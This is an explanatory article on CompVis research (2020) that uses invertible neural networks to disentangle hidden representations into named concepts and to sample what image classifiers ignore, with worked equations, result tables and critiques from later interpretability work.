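# CompVis research on interpreting and disentangling deep network representations

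## Hidden representations, disentangling and invertible networks

A neural network that recognises images turns each picture into a list of numbers, then turns that list into a new one at each layer until the last gives an answer such as "this is a 3". People can understand the answer but not the lists in between, which are called the network's hidden representations. Between April and December 2020, Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Björn Ommer of CompVis, a computer vision group then at Heidelberg University, published three papers on making these representations understandable. They used invertible neural networks (INNs), which can also run backwards to recover the exact input from the output.

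*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020) separates a representation into concepts a person can name. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) shows what a network has learned to ignore, and *Network-to-Network Translation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) translates one network's representation into another's. CompVis later moved to LMU Munich, and some of these techniques were reused in latent diffusion, the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

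### Motives and funding

Esser and colleagues call interpretability "a prerequisite for safeguarding AI". They argue that users need to know what a representation has failed to learn so they can predict which data the model will fail on. The German project "KI Absicherung" helped fund all three papers, and *Absicherung* can be translated as "safeguarding".

Car manufacturers that use neural networks to detect pedestrians have to show that the networks are safe, but the usual methods for doing so assume that engineers can trace a system's decisions. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*, the project's partners wanted a verifiable chain of arguments for the AI functions in highly automated vehicles, with pedestrian detection as the main test case and an open statement of any remaining risk. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the project ran from July 2019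 to June 2022 and had 24 partners, including Heidelberg University, under the lead of Volkswagen. Its budget was €41 million, of which the federal economics ministry provided €19.2 million.

None of the three papers tests a pedestrian detector, though. Their experiments use digits, faces, animals and the like. The translation paper also opens with a different problem, the cost of training large models. Rombach and colleagues want to find new uses for these models without retraining them, and diagnosing what a model has learned is third in their list of aims.

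### Why single neurons are hard to read

A 28-by-28-pixel colour picture of a handwritten red 3 is a list of 2,352 numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier has to name the digit. Colour does not help it, because the colours in its training data are random. Cutting the classifier at some layer splits it into E, everything up to the cut, and G, everything after it. The representation of the picture x is z = E(x), and the answer is G(z). In the digit classifier that Esser and colleagues examined, z has 64 numbers.

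The obvious way to interpret z is to look at each neuron separately, to find one whose activation rises for a 3 and one whose activation rises for red. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this into a measurement in *Network Dissection*. They collected images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to whole scenes. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the labelled regions. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap (intersection divided by union) exceeded 0.04, a low threshold that many units exceeded.

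Then they randomly rotated the 256 units of one layer, which mixes every unit with every other. A later layer can undo the rotation, so the network classifies exactly as well as before. Yet the rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer distinct concept detectors. Single neurons in a trained network are therefore more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons, and a network can lose this property without losing accuracy.

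Even a network with more meaningful units is far from having one neuron per concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that a layer has far fewer channels than there are things to recognise in a complex scene, so it must represent them with combinations of channels. Using the same concept labels, they compared the best single filter (a convolutional network's unit, applied at every position in the image) with a learned weighting of all filters in the layer. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the weighting did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7 per cent of concepts in outlining them and 88.1 per cent in detecting whether they were present. Most of the failures they examined came from concepts with very few training examples or very small objects. Outlining worked best with about 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects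 and 128 for colours.

Different concepts also share filters. One filter in that layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15 per cent of the filters in the first layer were each the best filter for 20 or more concepts. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses Network Dissection and Net2Vec as baselines, with Net2Vec tested both in full and restricted to 16 filters.

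In a distributed code, each concept spreads over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The redness of the red 3, for example, may be spread over forty of the 64 numbers, most of which also help to tell a 3 from an 8. Increasing one of these shared numbers therefore affects both the colour and the digit. A network can be forced to keep its concepts apart, but Esser and colleagues argue that distributed coding helps networks cope with noisy and varied inputs, and that such constraints typically reduce performance. Fong and Vedaldi had already acknowledged that their own method is limited to linear combinations of filters. The Heidelberg group addressed this with a non-linear translation that leaves the network unchanged.

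### Disentangling and invariance

Disentangling z means rewriting it so that separate groups of numbers, called factors, represent separate, statistically independent concepts. If this succeeds, one factor represents the digit, another the colour, and a residual factor everything else, such as slant and stroke width. A red 3 and a green 3 then have the same digit factor but different colour factors.

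Invariance concerns what information z contains. If the classifier is invariant to colour, the red 3 and the green 3 produce the same z, and no transformation of z can recover the colour. A disentangled representation still contains the colour, in a separate factor. People confuse the two ideas because a good digit factor is itself invariant to colour. Real classifiers usually discard most of the colour but leave a faint trace of it in z.

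Unlike a classifier, an autoencoder is trained to rebuild images accurately. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The code has to keep the colour of the 3, or the decoder would rebuild it wrongly. Researchers can therefore look in the code for information that a classifier has discarded, and use the decoder to see how changing the code changes the image.

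### Earlier work in the group

By 2020, CompVis had spent two years separating the characteristics of images, mostly shape from appearance. Esser, Sutter and Ommer (2018), in *A Variational U-Net for Conditional Appearance and Shape Generation*, took the shape from an existing edge detector or body-joint estimator. A U-Net, a network with shortcuts that carry spatial detail from input to output, drew the image from that shape. The appearance came from a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a distribution of possible codes and is penalized for the information it stores in them. Since the shortcuts already supplied the shape, storing it in the appearance code would have increased the penalty without improving the image. Training needed only still images, without several views of the same person. On reconstructed fashion photographs, the model reached a structural similarity of 0.786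 to the originals, slightly above the 0.779 of the best variant of the leading earlier method. The method works only where a shape detector exists.

Two papers from 2019 removed the detector. In *Unsupervised Part-Based Disentangling of Object Shape and Appearance*, Lorenz, Bereska and colleagues (2019) made two altered copies of each image, one with changed colours and one with a warped outline. The model had to rebuild the original part by part, taking shape from the recoloured copy and appearance from the warped one. This required a shape code that stayed the same under recolouring and moved with the image under warping. The learned parts tracked real anatomy. When they were used to predict landmarks on cat faces, the error was 9.88 per cent of the distance between the eyes, against 15.35 per cent for the best earlier unsupervised method in the comparison. On celebrity faces, the error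 was no lower than the best competitor's.

*Unsupervised Robust Disentangling of Latent Characteristics for Image Synthesis* (Esser, Haux and Ommer, 2019) uses pairs of images with the same appearance to separate appearance from pose. One encoder reads the appearance from the first image, another reads the pose from the second, and a decoder rebuilds the second image. Without further constraints, such a model puts everything into the pose code. The usual remedy is to add a classifier that estimates how much information the two codes share, and to train the pose encoder to lower that estimate. The paper found that the encoder lowered the estimate without removing the shared information, which a second classifier could still detect because its gradients never reached the encoder. A measure of independence may therefore be unreliable when the model is trained against it. The method uses the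 gap between the two classifiers to decide how heavily to penalise all information in the pose code.

All three papers train the separation into the model from the start. This doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing classifier, because retraining it produces a different classifier. The 2020 work instead adds the separation to an already trained network.

### The limits of unsupervised disentangling

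Each of these models also had help from a shape detector, a known set of distortions, or matched pairs. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that some help is necessary. They showed that for two or more independent factors, infinitely many one-to-one maps leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every factor.

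Suppose the colour and shape of a digit were one number each, a and b, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The numbers (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, and together they determine a and b, so they describe the same images. But each of them mixes colour with shape. An algorithm given only images cannot determine which pair separates colour from shape without labels or assumptions about the model and the data.

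The theorem is about arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues concede that real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit, though their experiments give little evidence of this. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets, mostly simple shapes and toy objects. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the scores used to measure disentanglement do not always reflect the same definition of it.

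The Heidelberg papers mostly account for this by defining a concept through pairs of images that share it, such as two pictures of a 3 in different colours. The interpretation network can also work without such pairs. In that mode it makes the numbers independent, and the user has to find a meaning for them afterwards. The rotation above applies directly to this mode, so independence alone gives no reason to expect that any one number will match a concept.

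### How an invertible network works

An invertible network T turns the list z into a new list T(z) of the same length, and its inverse turns T(z) back into z. This round trip can therefore be inserted between E and G without changing the original network's output. Ordinary layers can't be reversed this way. Many of them, for example, set all negative values to zero, after which the original values can't be recovered.

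The way round this is the coupling layer, which Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, used to model probability distributions. In the form the Heidelberg group uses, the layer splits its input into two halves, h1 and h2. Two ordinary networks read h2 and return a scale s and a shift t. The layer then replaces h1 and keeps h2:

new h1 = h1 · s(h2) + t(h2)

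The inverse runs the same two networks on h2, which is unchanged, to get the same scale and shift, then subtracts the shift and divides by the scale. This never requires inverting the networks themselves, so they can be arbitrarily complex. The scale only has to be nonzero, which Real NVP ensures by taking an exponential.

Suppose h1 = 2 and the networks return a scale of 2 and a shift of 1. The new value is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Inverting the step recovers h1 = (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

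A second step updates h2 in the same way, with a scale and shift computed from the new h1. After each pair of steps, the group adds a layer that rescales and shifts every channel and another that shuffles the channels in a fixed order, so that the next block combines different channels. Both layers are easy to invert. A stack of these blocks can change a representation greatly while remaining exactly invertible. If the scale and shift networks also take outside information as input, the result is a conditional INN, which the later two papers use.

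Invertibility has a second benefit: it gives an exact probability for every z. The aim of training is that T(z) should follow a simple distribution, usually the standard normal. The change-of-variables formula then gives the probability density of z itself:

log p(z) = log p(T(z)) + log|det T'(z)|

On the right, p(T(z)) is the height of the bell curve at the point where z lands. T'(z) is the Jacobian, the table of all derivatives of T's outputs with respect to its inputs, and its determinant measures how much T stretches space around z. In the worked example the layer doubles distances, so the log-determinant is log 2, about 0.69. The value 2 lands on 5, far out in the tail, and the formula gives a log-density of about −12.7. With a shift of −4 it would land on 0, and the log-density would be about −0.2. Training adjusts the networks to raise the log-density over all the data at once. The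 log-determinant prevents them from doing this by shrinking everything towards zero, because a scale of 0.001 contributes −6.9.

Computing the determinant would take a lot of computation for a general network with thousands of inputs, but it takes very little in a coupling step. Half of the input passes through unchanged, so the table of derivatives is triangular, as the appendix of *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (2025) shows. The determinant of a triangular table is the product of its diagonal entries, so its logarithm here is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. The complicated derivatives of the scale and shift networks are off the diagonal and don't affect the result.

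A network trained this way is also called a normalizing flow. It can generate a plausible z by running T backwards on random numbers drawn from the bell curve. If z is the code of an autoencoder, the decoder turns it into a new picture.

Researchers commonly score such pictures with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It passes real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and summarises the resulting features of each set by a mean μ and a covariance Σ. The score is the distance between the two summaries:

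FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero. FID measures a whole collection of images, so a generator can score well even if its "colour" factor also changes the digit.

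## An invertible network that separates a representation into concepts

Esser and colleagues insert the invertible network T between E and G and divide its output into factors:

T(z) = (factor 0, factor 1, …, factor K)

Factors 1 to K stand for concepts the user has chosen, and factor 0 is the residual. Because T is invertible, any change to a factor corresponds to exactly one change in z. To turn a red 3 green, a user computes the factors of the red 3 and of some green digit, replaces the red 3's colour factor with the green digit's, and runs T backwards to get an altered representation z*. They then run G on z*. The output should be a picture of a green 3 if G is the decoder of an autoencoder, or still the answer "3" if G is the rest of a classifier.

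### Training on pairs of images

Two 3s in different colours define "digit", and a 3 and a 7 in the same red define "colour". T learns from such pairs which information belongs in which factor.

The model treats all the factors of a single image as independent and standard normal. For a pair, let a be the value of the shared factor in the first image and b its value in the second. The model assumes that a predicts b:

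b ~ N(ρa, 1 − ρ²)

This is a normal distribution with mean ρa and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two images. This variance keeps b standard normal on its own, since ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. Esser and colleagues set ρ to 0.9 to allow for badly matched pairs, because a correlation of 1 would require identical values. The other factors of the second image, written r, are standard normal and uncorrelated with the first image.

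The probability density of the pair is the density of z₁ times the density of z₂ given z₁. Applying the change-of-variables formula to each and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss, up to a constant:

loss = ½|T(z₁)|² − log|det T'(z₁)| + ½|r|² + ½|b − ρa|²/(1 − ρ²) − log|det T'(z₂)|

The coefficients of one half come from the exponent of the bell curve. The printed equations omit them, but Esser and colleagues' released code includes them. The equations as printed would give the same factors, but with a variance of one half instead of one.

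Suppose the digit factor is a single number, and T assigns 1 to the first 3 and −1 to the second. With a correlation of 0.9, the shared term is (−1 − 0.9)²/(1 − 0.81) = 3.61/0.19 = 19, or 9.5 after halving. If T assigns 1 and 0.9, the term is 0. In a pair that didn't share the digit, the −1 would have contributed only 0.5. This penalty keeps colour out of the digit factor, because two 3s in random colours would otherwise get very different values there. The released settings use a correlation of 0.975, which raises the term for the same two values from 19 to 79 before halving.

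The loss keeps digit information out of the colour factor less directly. No term compares the colour factors of two 3s, so digit information in them adds no penalty of its own. But moving that information to the digit factor lowers the loss, because the first image's digit factor then helps to predict the second's.

### Where the concepts come from

Pairs are easy to make from labelled data. For the coloured digits, the released code picks a concept at random, then draws either another example of the same digit in a new colour or a random digit in the same colour. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it picks one of four labelled attributes (glasses, gender, beard or smile) and draws a second face at random from those with the same label for that attribute.

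Most concepts have no labels, so Esser and colleagues also let the user define one with two sketches. For roundness, one sketch consists mostly of round curves and the other mostly of angular ones. A style-transfer algorithm, which redraws one picture in the style of another, then makes a round and an angular version of every training image. Any two of the three versions (original, round and angular) form a pair that differs in roundness and should agree in everything else. The loss therefore swaps the roles of the factors, so that every factor except roundness is treated as correlated across the pair.

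This saves the user from labelling thousands of images, but the definition of the concept then depends on the style-transfer algorithm. If the algorithm also changes the texture of an animal's fur when it rounds the outlines, the "roundness" factor will include texture.

### How large each factor should be

The sizes of the factors have to add up to the length of z. Esser and colleagues reason that a concept the network has captured needs more of this space than one it ignores. They estimate how well the network has captured a concept by checking whether each neuron has correlated activations across pairs that share it. The score sₖ of a concept is the sum of these correlations over all N neurons. The residual gets the maximum score, N, and the sizes are:

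Nₖ = ⌊N · exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and the residual takes whatever is left. For the coloured digits, where z has 64 numbers, the paper reports these sizes:

| Network | Digit | Colour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Classifier | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The classifier's colour factor is smaller than the autoencoder's, as expected of a network that ignores colour. But a calculation that isn't in the paper shows that the printed formula can't have produced these sizes. With 64 neurons, the residual scores 64. A concept with an average correlation of 0.7 scores 44.8, so its share is e^−19.2 times the residual's, or about five billionths, which rounds down to zero numbers. For the colour factor to get 11 numbers, the average correlation would have to be about 0.98, which would be surprising in a classifier that supposedly ignores colour.

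Averaging the correlations instead of summing them reproduces the table. The residual then scores 1, and correlations of 0.7 for digit and 0 for colour give sizes of 22 for digit, 11 for colour and 31 for the residual. The released code similarly divides the summed covariance by the summed variance, so that a perfectly correlated concept scores 1, and sets the residual's score to 1. Its documentation lists 22, 11 and 31 for the classifier and 13, 17 and 34 for the autoencoder, close to the published sizes.

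Under this rule, though, a concept with no correlation still gets 11 or 12 numbers, because exp(0) is 1. The classifier's 11 numbers for colour are therefore about what a completely discarded concept would get. The autoencoder's sizes imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 for colour and only 0 to 0.13 for the digit, yet an autoencoder's code has to contain the digit. Neuron-by-neuron correlation evidently misses information that a network stores in more complicated patterns, so a small factor is weak evidence that the network has ignored a concept.

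The sizes may not matter much for editing images. The released settings use the estimated sizes only for the classifier and divide the autoencoders' codes into nearly equal parts.

### Swapping factors in autoencoders

Esser and colleagues first tested the method on autoencoders. On AnimalFaces, a set of animal portraits, they trained T with one factor for the kind of animal and a residual. Combining the residual of one picture with the animal factor of another produced the second animal facing the same way as the first. On DeepFashion, a set of photographs of people in many poses, the same procedure transferred one person's appearance to someone in a different pose. On the coloured digits, they swapped digit, colour and residual separately.

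The paper shows these results as grids of pictures and doesn't measure how often a swap changes only what it should. The pictures are good evidence that T can find a part of the code that controls the kind of animal in the decoded image. But an autoencoder doesn't classify the animal in its input, so the swaps mainly demonstrate image editing.

Later users of the method have also been interested in editing. The survey *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021) places the method among normalizing flows that learn from pairs of similar images. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2023) adapted it to text in *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks*. They froze a sentence autoencoder built from the language models BERT and GPT-2, and trained an invertible network on its codes. They pulled together the codes of sentences with the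 same word in the same role, such as "animals" as the one doing the action, instead of using pairs.

They then trained three types of simple classifier to tell these groups apart. All three did better on the supervised codes than on those of Optimus, an earlier sentence autoencoder. Without supervision, the invertible network beat Optimus on two of the three. These results are independent evidence, from a distant field, that the approach can reorganise the code of a frozen model. The experiment doesn't test whether the model itself relies on the resulting groups.

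### Changing a classifier's representation

Esser and colleagues took a digit classifier that was about 97 per cent accurate and trained the invertible network T to separate its representation into digit, colour and residual factors. They then changed one factor in small random steps, with a pull that kept it from drifting too far, and held the others fixed. After each step, they ran T backwards and passed the result to the rest of the classifier. Changing the digit factor often changed the classifier's answer. Changing the colour factor had almost no effect, and the representation mostly stayed within the cluster for its original digit.

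Esser and colleagues did the same with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, which they had trained to recognise the animals in AnimalFaces. This time the factors were roundness, greyscale and a residual. Changing greyscale had little effect on the classifier's output, but changing roundness often altered its prediction. They conclude that the classifier relies to some degree on the shape of contours.

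These tests are causal because G comes from the original network and the experimenters change only its input. However, in the digit classifier, G is a single linear layer that turns the 64 numbers into ten scores, so at most ten independent directions in z can affect the answer. The classifier could still store colour in the other 54 directions, which the last layer ignores. The colour factor may also contain little colour, since the size rule would give it about 11 numbers in any case. Recolouring the input image would test more directly whether the classifier ignores colour.

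The roundness result is more informative because the answers did change. Something in the factor therefore affects the classifier, but whether it is roundness depends on how well the sketches and T isolated roundness.

### Beards and gender

Invertibility guarantees that T loses no information. A random reshuffling of the 64 numbers would lose none either, so invertibility isn't evidence that the factors are concepts the network uses. T's training uses only z and the pairs, not G, and whatever occurs together in the data can end up in the same factor.

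In an experiment on CelebA, for example, Esser and colleagues trained T without pairs, then encoded faces with and without beards. They used the difference between the average encodings of the two groups as a "beard" direction. Moving four faces along this direction gave them all beards, but also changed the gender of three. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the photographs.

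Training with pairs doesn't remove the problem. Two bearded faces drawn at random will almost always both be men, so the pairs meant to define "beard" also share gender. The model also requires independent factors, but the real concepts are dependent. In the supplement, a plot of the CelebA factors has an empty corner where women with beards would be. Pairs could separate the two concepts only if they included enough bearded women, either real or created by editing images.

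### Comparison with concept vectors

The beard direction is a concept vector, a single direction in a representation that stands for a concept. Concept vectors are simpler than T and can reveal mistakes in real classifiers. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022), Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. The concept "darkness" contributed heavily to the prediction, and most of the jack-o'-lanterns in the data had dark backgrounds.

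T helps when a concept doesn't follow a straight line in the representation. Esser and colleagues moved in a straight line between two autoencoder codes and got pictures with double images. The pictures stayed plausible when they did the same between the outputs of T and mapped each step back.

Correlated concepts are also a problem for concept vectors. Leemann and colleagues asked when a method can provably recover the true concepts without labels, assuming that each one exists as a direction in the representation. Independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions, succeeds if the concepts are independent and at most one of them follows a bell curve. Beard and gender are not independent. T without pairs also can't use departures from a bell curve to tell concepts apart, as independent component analysis does, because it trains every number to follow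 one.

Leemann and colleagues separate correlated concepts by how each one affects pixels. A small change to a bird's wing alters different pixels from a small change to its head, even if wing and head colours usually go together. They proved that this can identify correlated concepts if the encoder preserves the concepts and ignores all other changes to the image. In their experiments, such methods matched the true concepts up to 29 per cent better than competing ones. It's less clear how much this would help with beards and gender, which affect many of the same pixels.

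### Do edits reveal what a network uses?

Even a perfectly separated concept might play no part in the network's decisions. Researchers studying language models have examined this problem with a procedure much like that of Esser and colleagues. They map a representation through an invertible function, replace part of the result with the corresponding part from another input, map the modified result back and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as it would under a hypothesized algorithm, they take this as evidence that the network implements that algorithm.

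Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this evidence can be worthless, because under fairly mild assumptions a flexible enough function can match any network to any algorithm. They tested this by having language models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With an invertible neural network as the function, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

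The result doesn't carry over directly to T, although T is also a flexible invertible network. Sutter and colleagues trained their functions to make the swaps produce the predicted outputs. Esser and colleagues trained T without using the classifier's outputs, so the classifier's response to a change in roundness is a real test.

Restricting the function to simple linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an added neuron that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this neuron with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined feature between sentences then makes gender appear to control the verb.

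They found a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Using a nearly rotational map, they found a feature that seemed to carry the one from the units to the tens, and swapping it changed the sum accordingly. But removing the two dimensions containing this feature lowered accuracy only to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed it. Sutter and colleagues caution that the removal test isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

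Esser and colleagues report no removal test. For roundness, this test would hold the factor at the same value for every image and measure how many animals ResNet-50 still recognises. A large drop in that number would be much better evidence that the classifier normally relies on roundness than a change in its answer after an edit.

Sparse autoencoders, now a common tool for interpreting language models, raise the same question. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It doesn't need concepts defined in advance, so it can find features that no one thought to look for, whereas T with pairs is limited to the concepts it is given. However, its reconstruction is only approximate, and people have to work out afterwards what the features mean. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues speculate that a sparse autoencoder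 could also merge a direction that merely registers a concept with an unrelated one that controls the output. They didn't test this, but the removal test would apply to such a feature just as it does to one of T's factors.

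## Showing what a network has learned to ignore

The interpretation network T can only rearrange what z contains, so it can't show what a classifier has discarded. Rombach and colleagues therefore generate many pictures with the same z. The network ignores whatever varies among these pictures and has kept whatever stays the same.

A red 3, a green 3 and a blue 3 can all produce the same z, so inverting z has many correct answers. A network trained to give a single answer tends to return their average, such as a greyish 3 that looks like none of them. Rombach and colleagues showed this in the translation paper by replacing their own method with an ordinary network. They used it to rebuild photographs from the layers of a segmentation model, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it shows. The ordinary network could rebuild photographs of animals from the early layers, which discard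 little, but it produced only an average image from the last layer.

### Sampling the discarded information

The method takes a full description of each picture from an autoencoder, whose code, c, has 64 numbers for the coloured digits and 128 for photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. A conditional INN, here called F, removes from c whatever z already supplies:

v = F(c | z)

The result, v, is called the residual. For any fixed z, F can run backwards to recover c from v. To find out what a network ignores, a user computes z for one picture, draws several random values of v, runs F backwards on each with z fixed, and decodes the resulting codes into pictures.

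Training changes only F and leaves the network under study and the autoencoder fixed. The same autoencoder can be used for every layer and every network trained on similar images. This makes comparisons between layers fairer, because the same decoder produces all the images.

Conditional INNs came from another Heidelberg group. Ardizzone, Lüth and colleagues (2019), in *Guided Image Generation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks*, noticed that the scale and shift networks in a coupling layer never have to run backwards, so they can read extra input:

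new h1 = h1 · s(h2, z) + t(h2, z)

The step remains invertible because the inverse also receives z. Ardizzone's group used this to colour greyscale photographs, with the greyscale picture as the condition and v determining the colours. They also generated handwritten digits, with the digit as the condition, and the same v produced the same handwriting style for all ten digits. Ardizzone and colleagues point out that this wasn't guaranteed, because the network could have learned ten unrelated transformations. Training F doesn't guarantee that a given v means the same thing for every z either, because rotating v differently for each z would leave the loss unchanged.

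### Keeping the residual independent of z

The random values of v have to be compatible with any z. If v still contained part of the digit, for instance, a random v could contradict the digit in z. Training therefore aims for a v that follows the standard normal distribution, q, whatever z is. The change-of-variables formula now has z as a condition:

log p(c | z) = log q(F(c | z)) + log|det F'(c | z)|

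Here F' contains the derivatives of v with respect to c. Taking the negative and dropping a constant gives the loss for one image:

loss = ½|F(c | z)|² − log|det F'(c | z)|

Minimising this loss also limits how much v can reveal about z. The argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are the same. The density of v given z is p(c | z) divided by |det F'(c | z)|. Inserting this into the definition of the divergence and averaging over the data gives:

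average KL(p(v | z) ‖ q(v)) = average of [−log q(v) − log|det F'(c | z)|] − H(c | z)

The bracket is the loss plus its constant. H(c | z) is the entropy of the code once z is known, and F can't change it, because it depends only on the data and the two frozen networks. The left side can also be split in another way:

average KL(p(v | z) ‖ q(v)) = I(v; z) + KL(p(v) ‖ q(v))

The mutual information I(v; z) measures how much information v contains about z. Since the last term can't be negative, the mutual information is at most the left side, and lowering the loss lowers this bound. At the lowest possible loss, v is independent of z. Rombach and colleagues give this bound in the translation paper. The equation in the main text omits the logarithm of the determinant, but the derivation in the supplement includes it.

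In the group's 2019 work on pose, an encoder learned to lower an estimate of shared information without removing the information. An upper bound avoids this problem, because the true amount can't exceed it. F also can't make v independent of z by discarding information, because c must remain exactly recoverable from v and z. But H(c | z) is unknown for real images, so the loss alone doesn't show how much information about z is still in v.

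### Reconstructions from AlexNet

Rombach and colleagues compared their samples with a method that Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had published in 2016, which trains a decoder to turn z directly into one picture. They retrained that method on the same animal photographs, with a similar decoder and the same measure of image error. The FID scores for five layers of AlexNet were:

| Layer of AlexNet | Conditional INN | Dosovitskiy and Brox |
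|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer (conv5) | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Third fully connected layer | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Output (class probabilities) | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The two methods perform similarly at conv5, where z still describes most of the picture. At the output, z is only a list of 1,000 class probabilities. These may indicate a wolf but leave much of its pose and surroundings undetermined, and the direct decoder fails almost completely.

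However, FID doesn't measure whether the samples fit z. A direct test would be to run the samples through AlexNet again and compare the resulting representations with z.

### What a digit classifier discards during training

In the clearest experiment, Rombach and colleagues trained SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, on digits with random foreground and background colours. They saved 20 versions of it between the start of training and step 40,000, and trained a conditional INN for each. They also used the factor-separating network from the first paper to divide the autoencoder's code into digit, foreground colour and background colour.

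They then measured how much of each factor z determines. They held v fixed, varied z across many images and computed the variance of the factor. Dividing this by the factor's total variance, with both z and v varying, gives the share explained by z:

| Factor | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2.57% | 36.08% |
| Background colour | 38.44% | 2.76% |

Before training, z contained mainly the background colour, which fills most of the pixels. At step 4,000, samples made from one picture showed different digits on similar backgrounds. At step 36,000, they nearly always showed the right digit, on backgrounds of many colours. Most of the change happened between steps 10,000 and 15,000.

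This goes further than the first paper's experiment on a digit classifier, where colour could have survived in directions that the last layer didn't use. F takes the whole representation as input, so it could have used any colour information it was able to extract. The percentages are more useful for comparing training steps than for measuring how much of a concept a network has learned. At step 36,000, for example, z explains only about a third of the digit factor although the samples rarely show the wrong digit, so the factor must also contain variation that doesn't affect which digit is shown.

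### Faces, glasses and textures

FaceNet is a face recognition network that turns a photograph into an embedding of 512 numbers. Photographs of the same person should have embeddings that are close together. Rombach and colleagues drew 250 samples for each of 100 faces at several layers. The variation among the samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, and the deeper layers increasingly ignored pose, as a face recogniser should. But samples for people with glasses still showed glasses at every layer, which suggested that FaceNet treats glasses as part of a person's identity.

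They checked this by swapping one factor of a face (hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age or smile) with that of another face, decoding the result and measuring how far FaceNet's embedding moved. FaceNet was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses. This is better evidence than the samples, because the edit changes the picture that FaceNet receives. But it doesn't show how often FaceNet would fail to recognise someone who puts on glasses. That would require photographs of the same people with and without glasses, and the threshold at which the system declares a match.

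A shorter experiment supported the hypothesis of Robert Geirhos and colleagues that standard image classifiers rely heavily on texture. For a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, a patch of texture alone produced samples of the right kind of object. Replacing an object's texture while keeping its shape made it unrecognisable to the network. A second ResNet-50, trained on photographs with altered textures, recognised shapes instead, and even sketches produced suitable samples.

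### Correlations that look like knowledge

The samples show which pictures are likely given z. This can differ from what the network responds to. Suppose z is a single number that depends only on hair length, and that people with longer hair wear more make-up in the training photographs. On a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, let:

make-up = 0.8z + 0.6v

The variables z and v are independent and standard normal. For a face with z = 1, the samples will have an average make-up of 0.8, compared with 0 for faces in general, and z explains 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variance in make-up. The network uses only hair, so removing the make-up from the photograph would leave z at 1, but a user would conclude from the samples that the network has learned a lot about make-up.

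The samples correctly show that z contains information about make-up, because hair length helps predict make-up. To find out whether the network uses make-up, the user has to change it in the picture and compute z again. The SqueezeNet result does not have this problem because the colours were random and independent of the digits. The FaceNet result needed the editing test, and even there the glasses factor may have changed other attributes that often occur with glasses.

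z can also contain information that comes from the attribute itself but has little effect on the answer. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, edited the background texture of photographs and traced the effect through several classifiers. In one classifier, channels that raise a class's score and channels that lower it both responded to the background, and on many images their contributions partly cancelled. Shu uses inverted images only to form hypotheses, and tests those hypotheses by changing inputs or hidden units.

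The autoencoder is another source of error. If its code loses small earrings, they will be missing from every sample, whether or not the network under study represents them. The training images also affect the samples. When Rombach and colleagues trained F on animal portraits, with FaceNet unchanged, the samples were animals. If every training photograph shows a face from the front, every sample will too, and a user could wrongly conclude that z has retained the pose.

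F also leaves out unnatural images by design, although a network may respond to them strongly. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that works backwards through a classifier layer by layer, sampling changes that each linear layer ignores. The method found images that resemble random noise but receive nearly perfect classification scores, a weakness that samples restricted to natural photographs would not reveal.

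### Did the model learn what causes beards?

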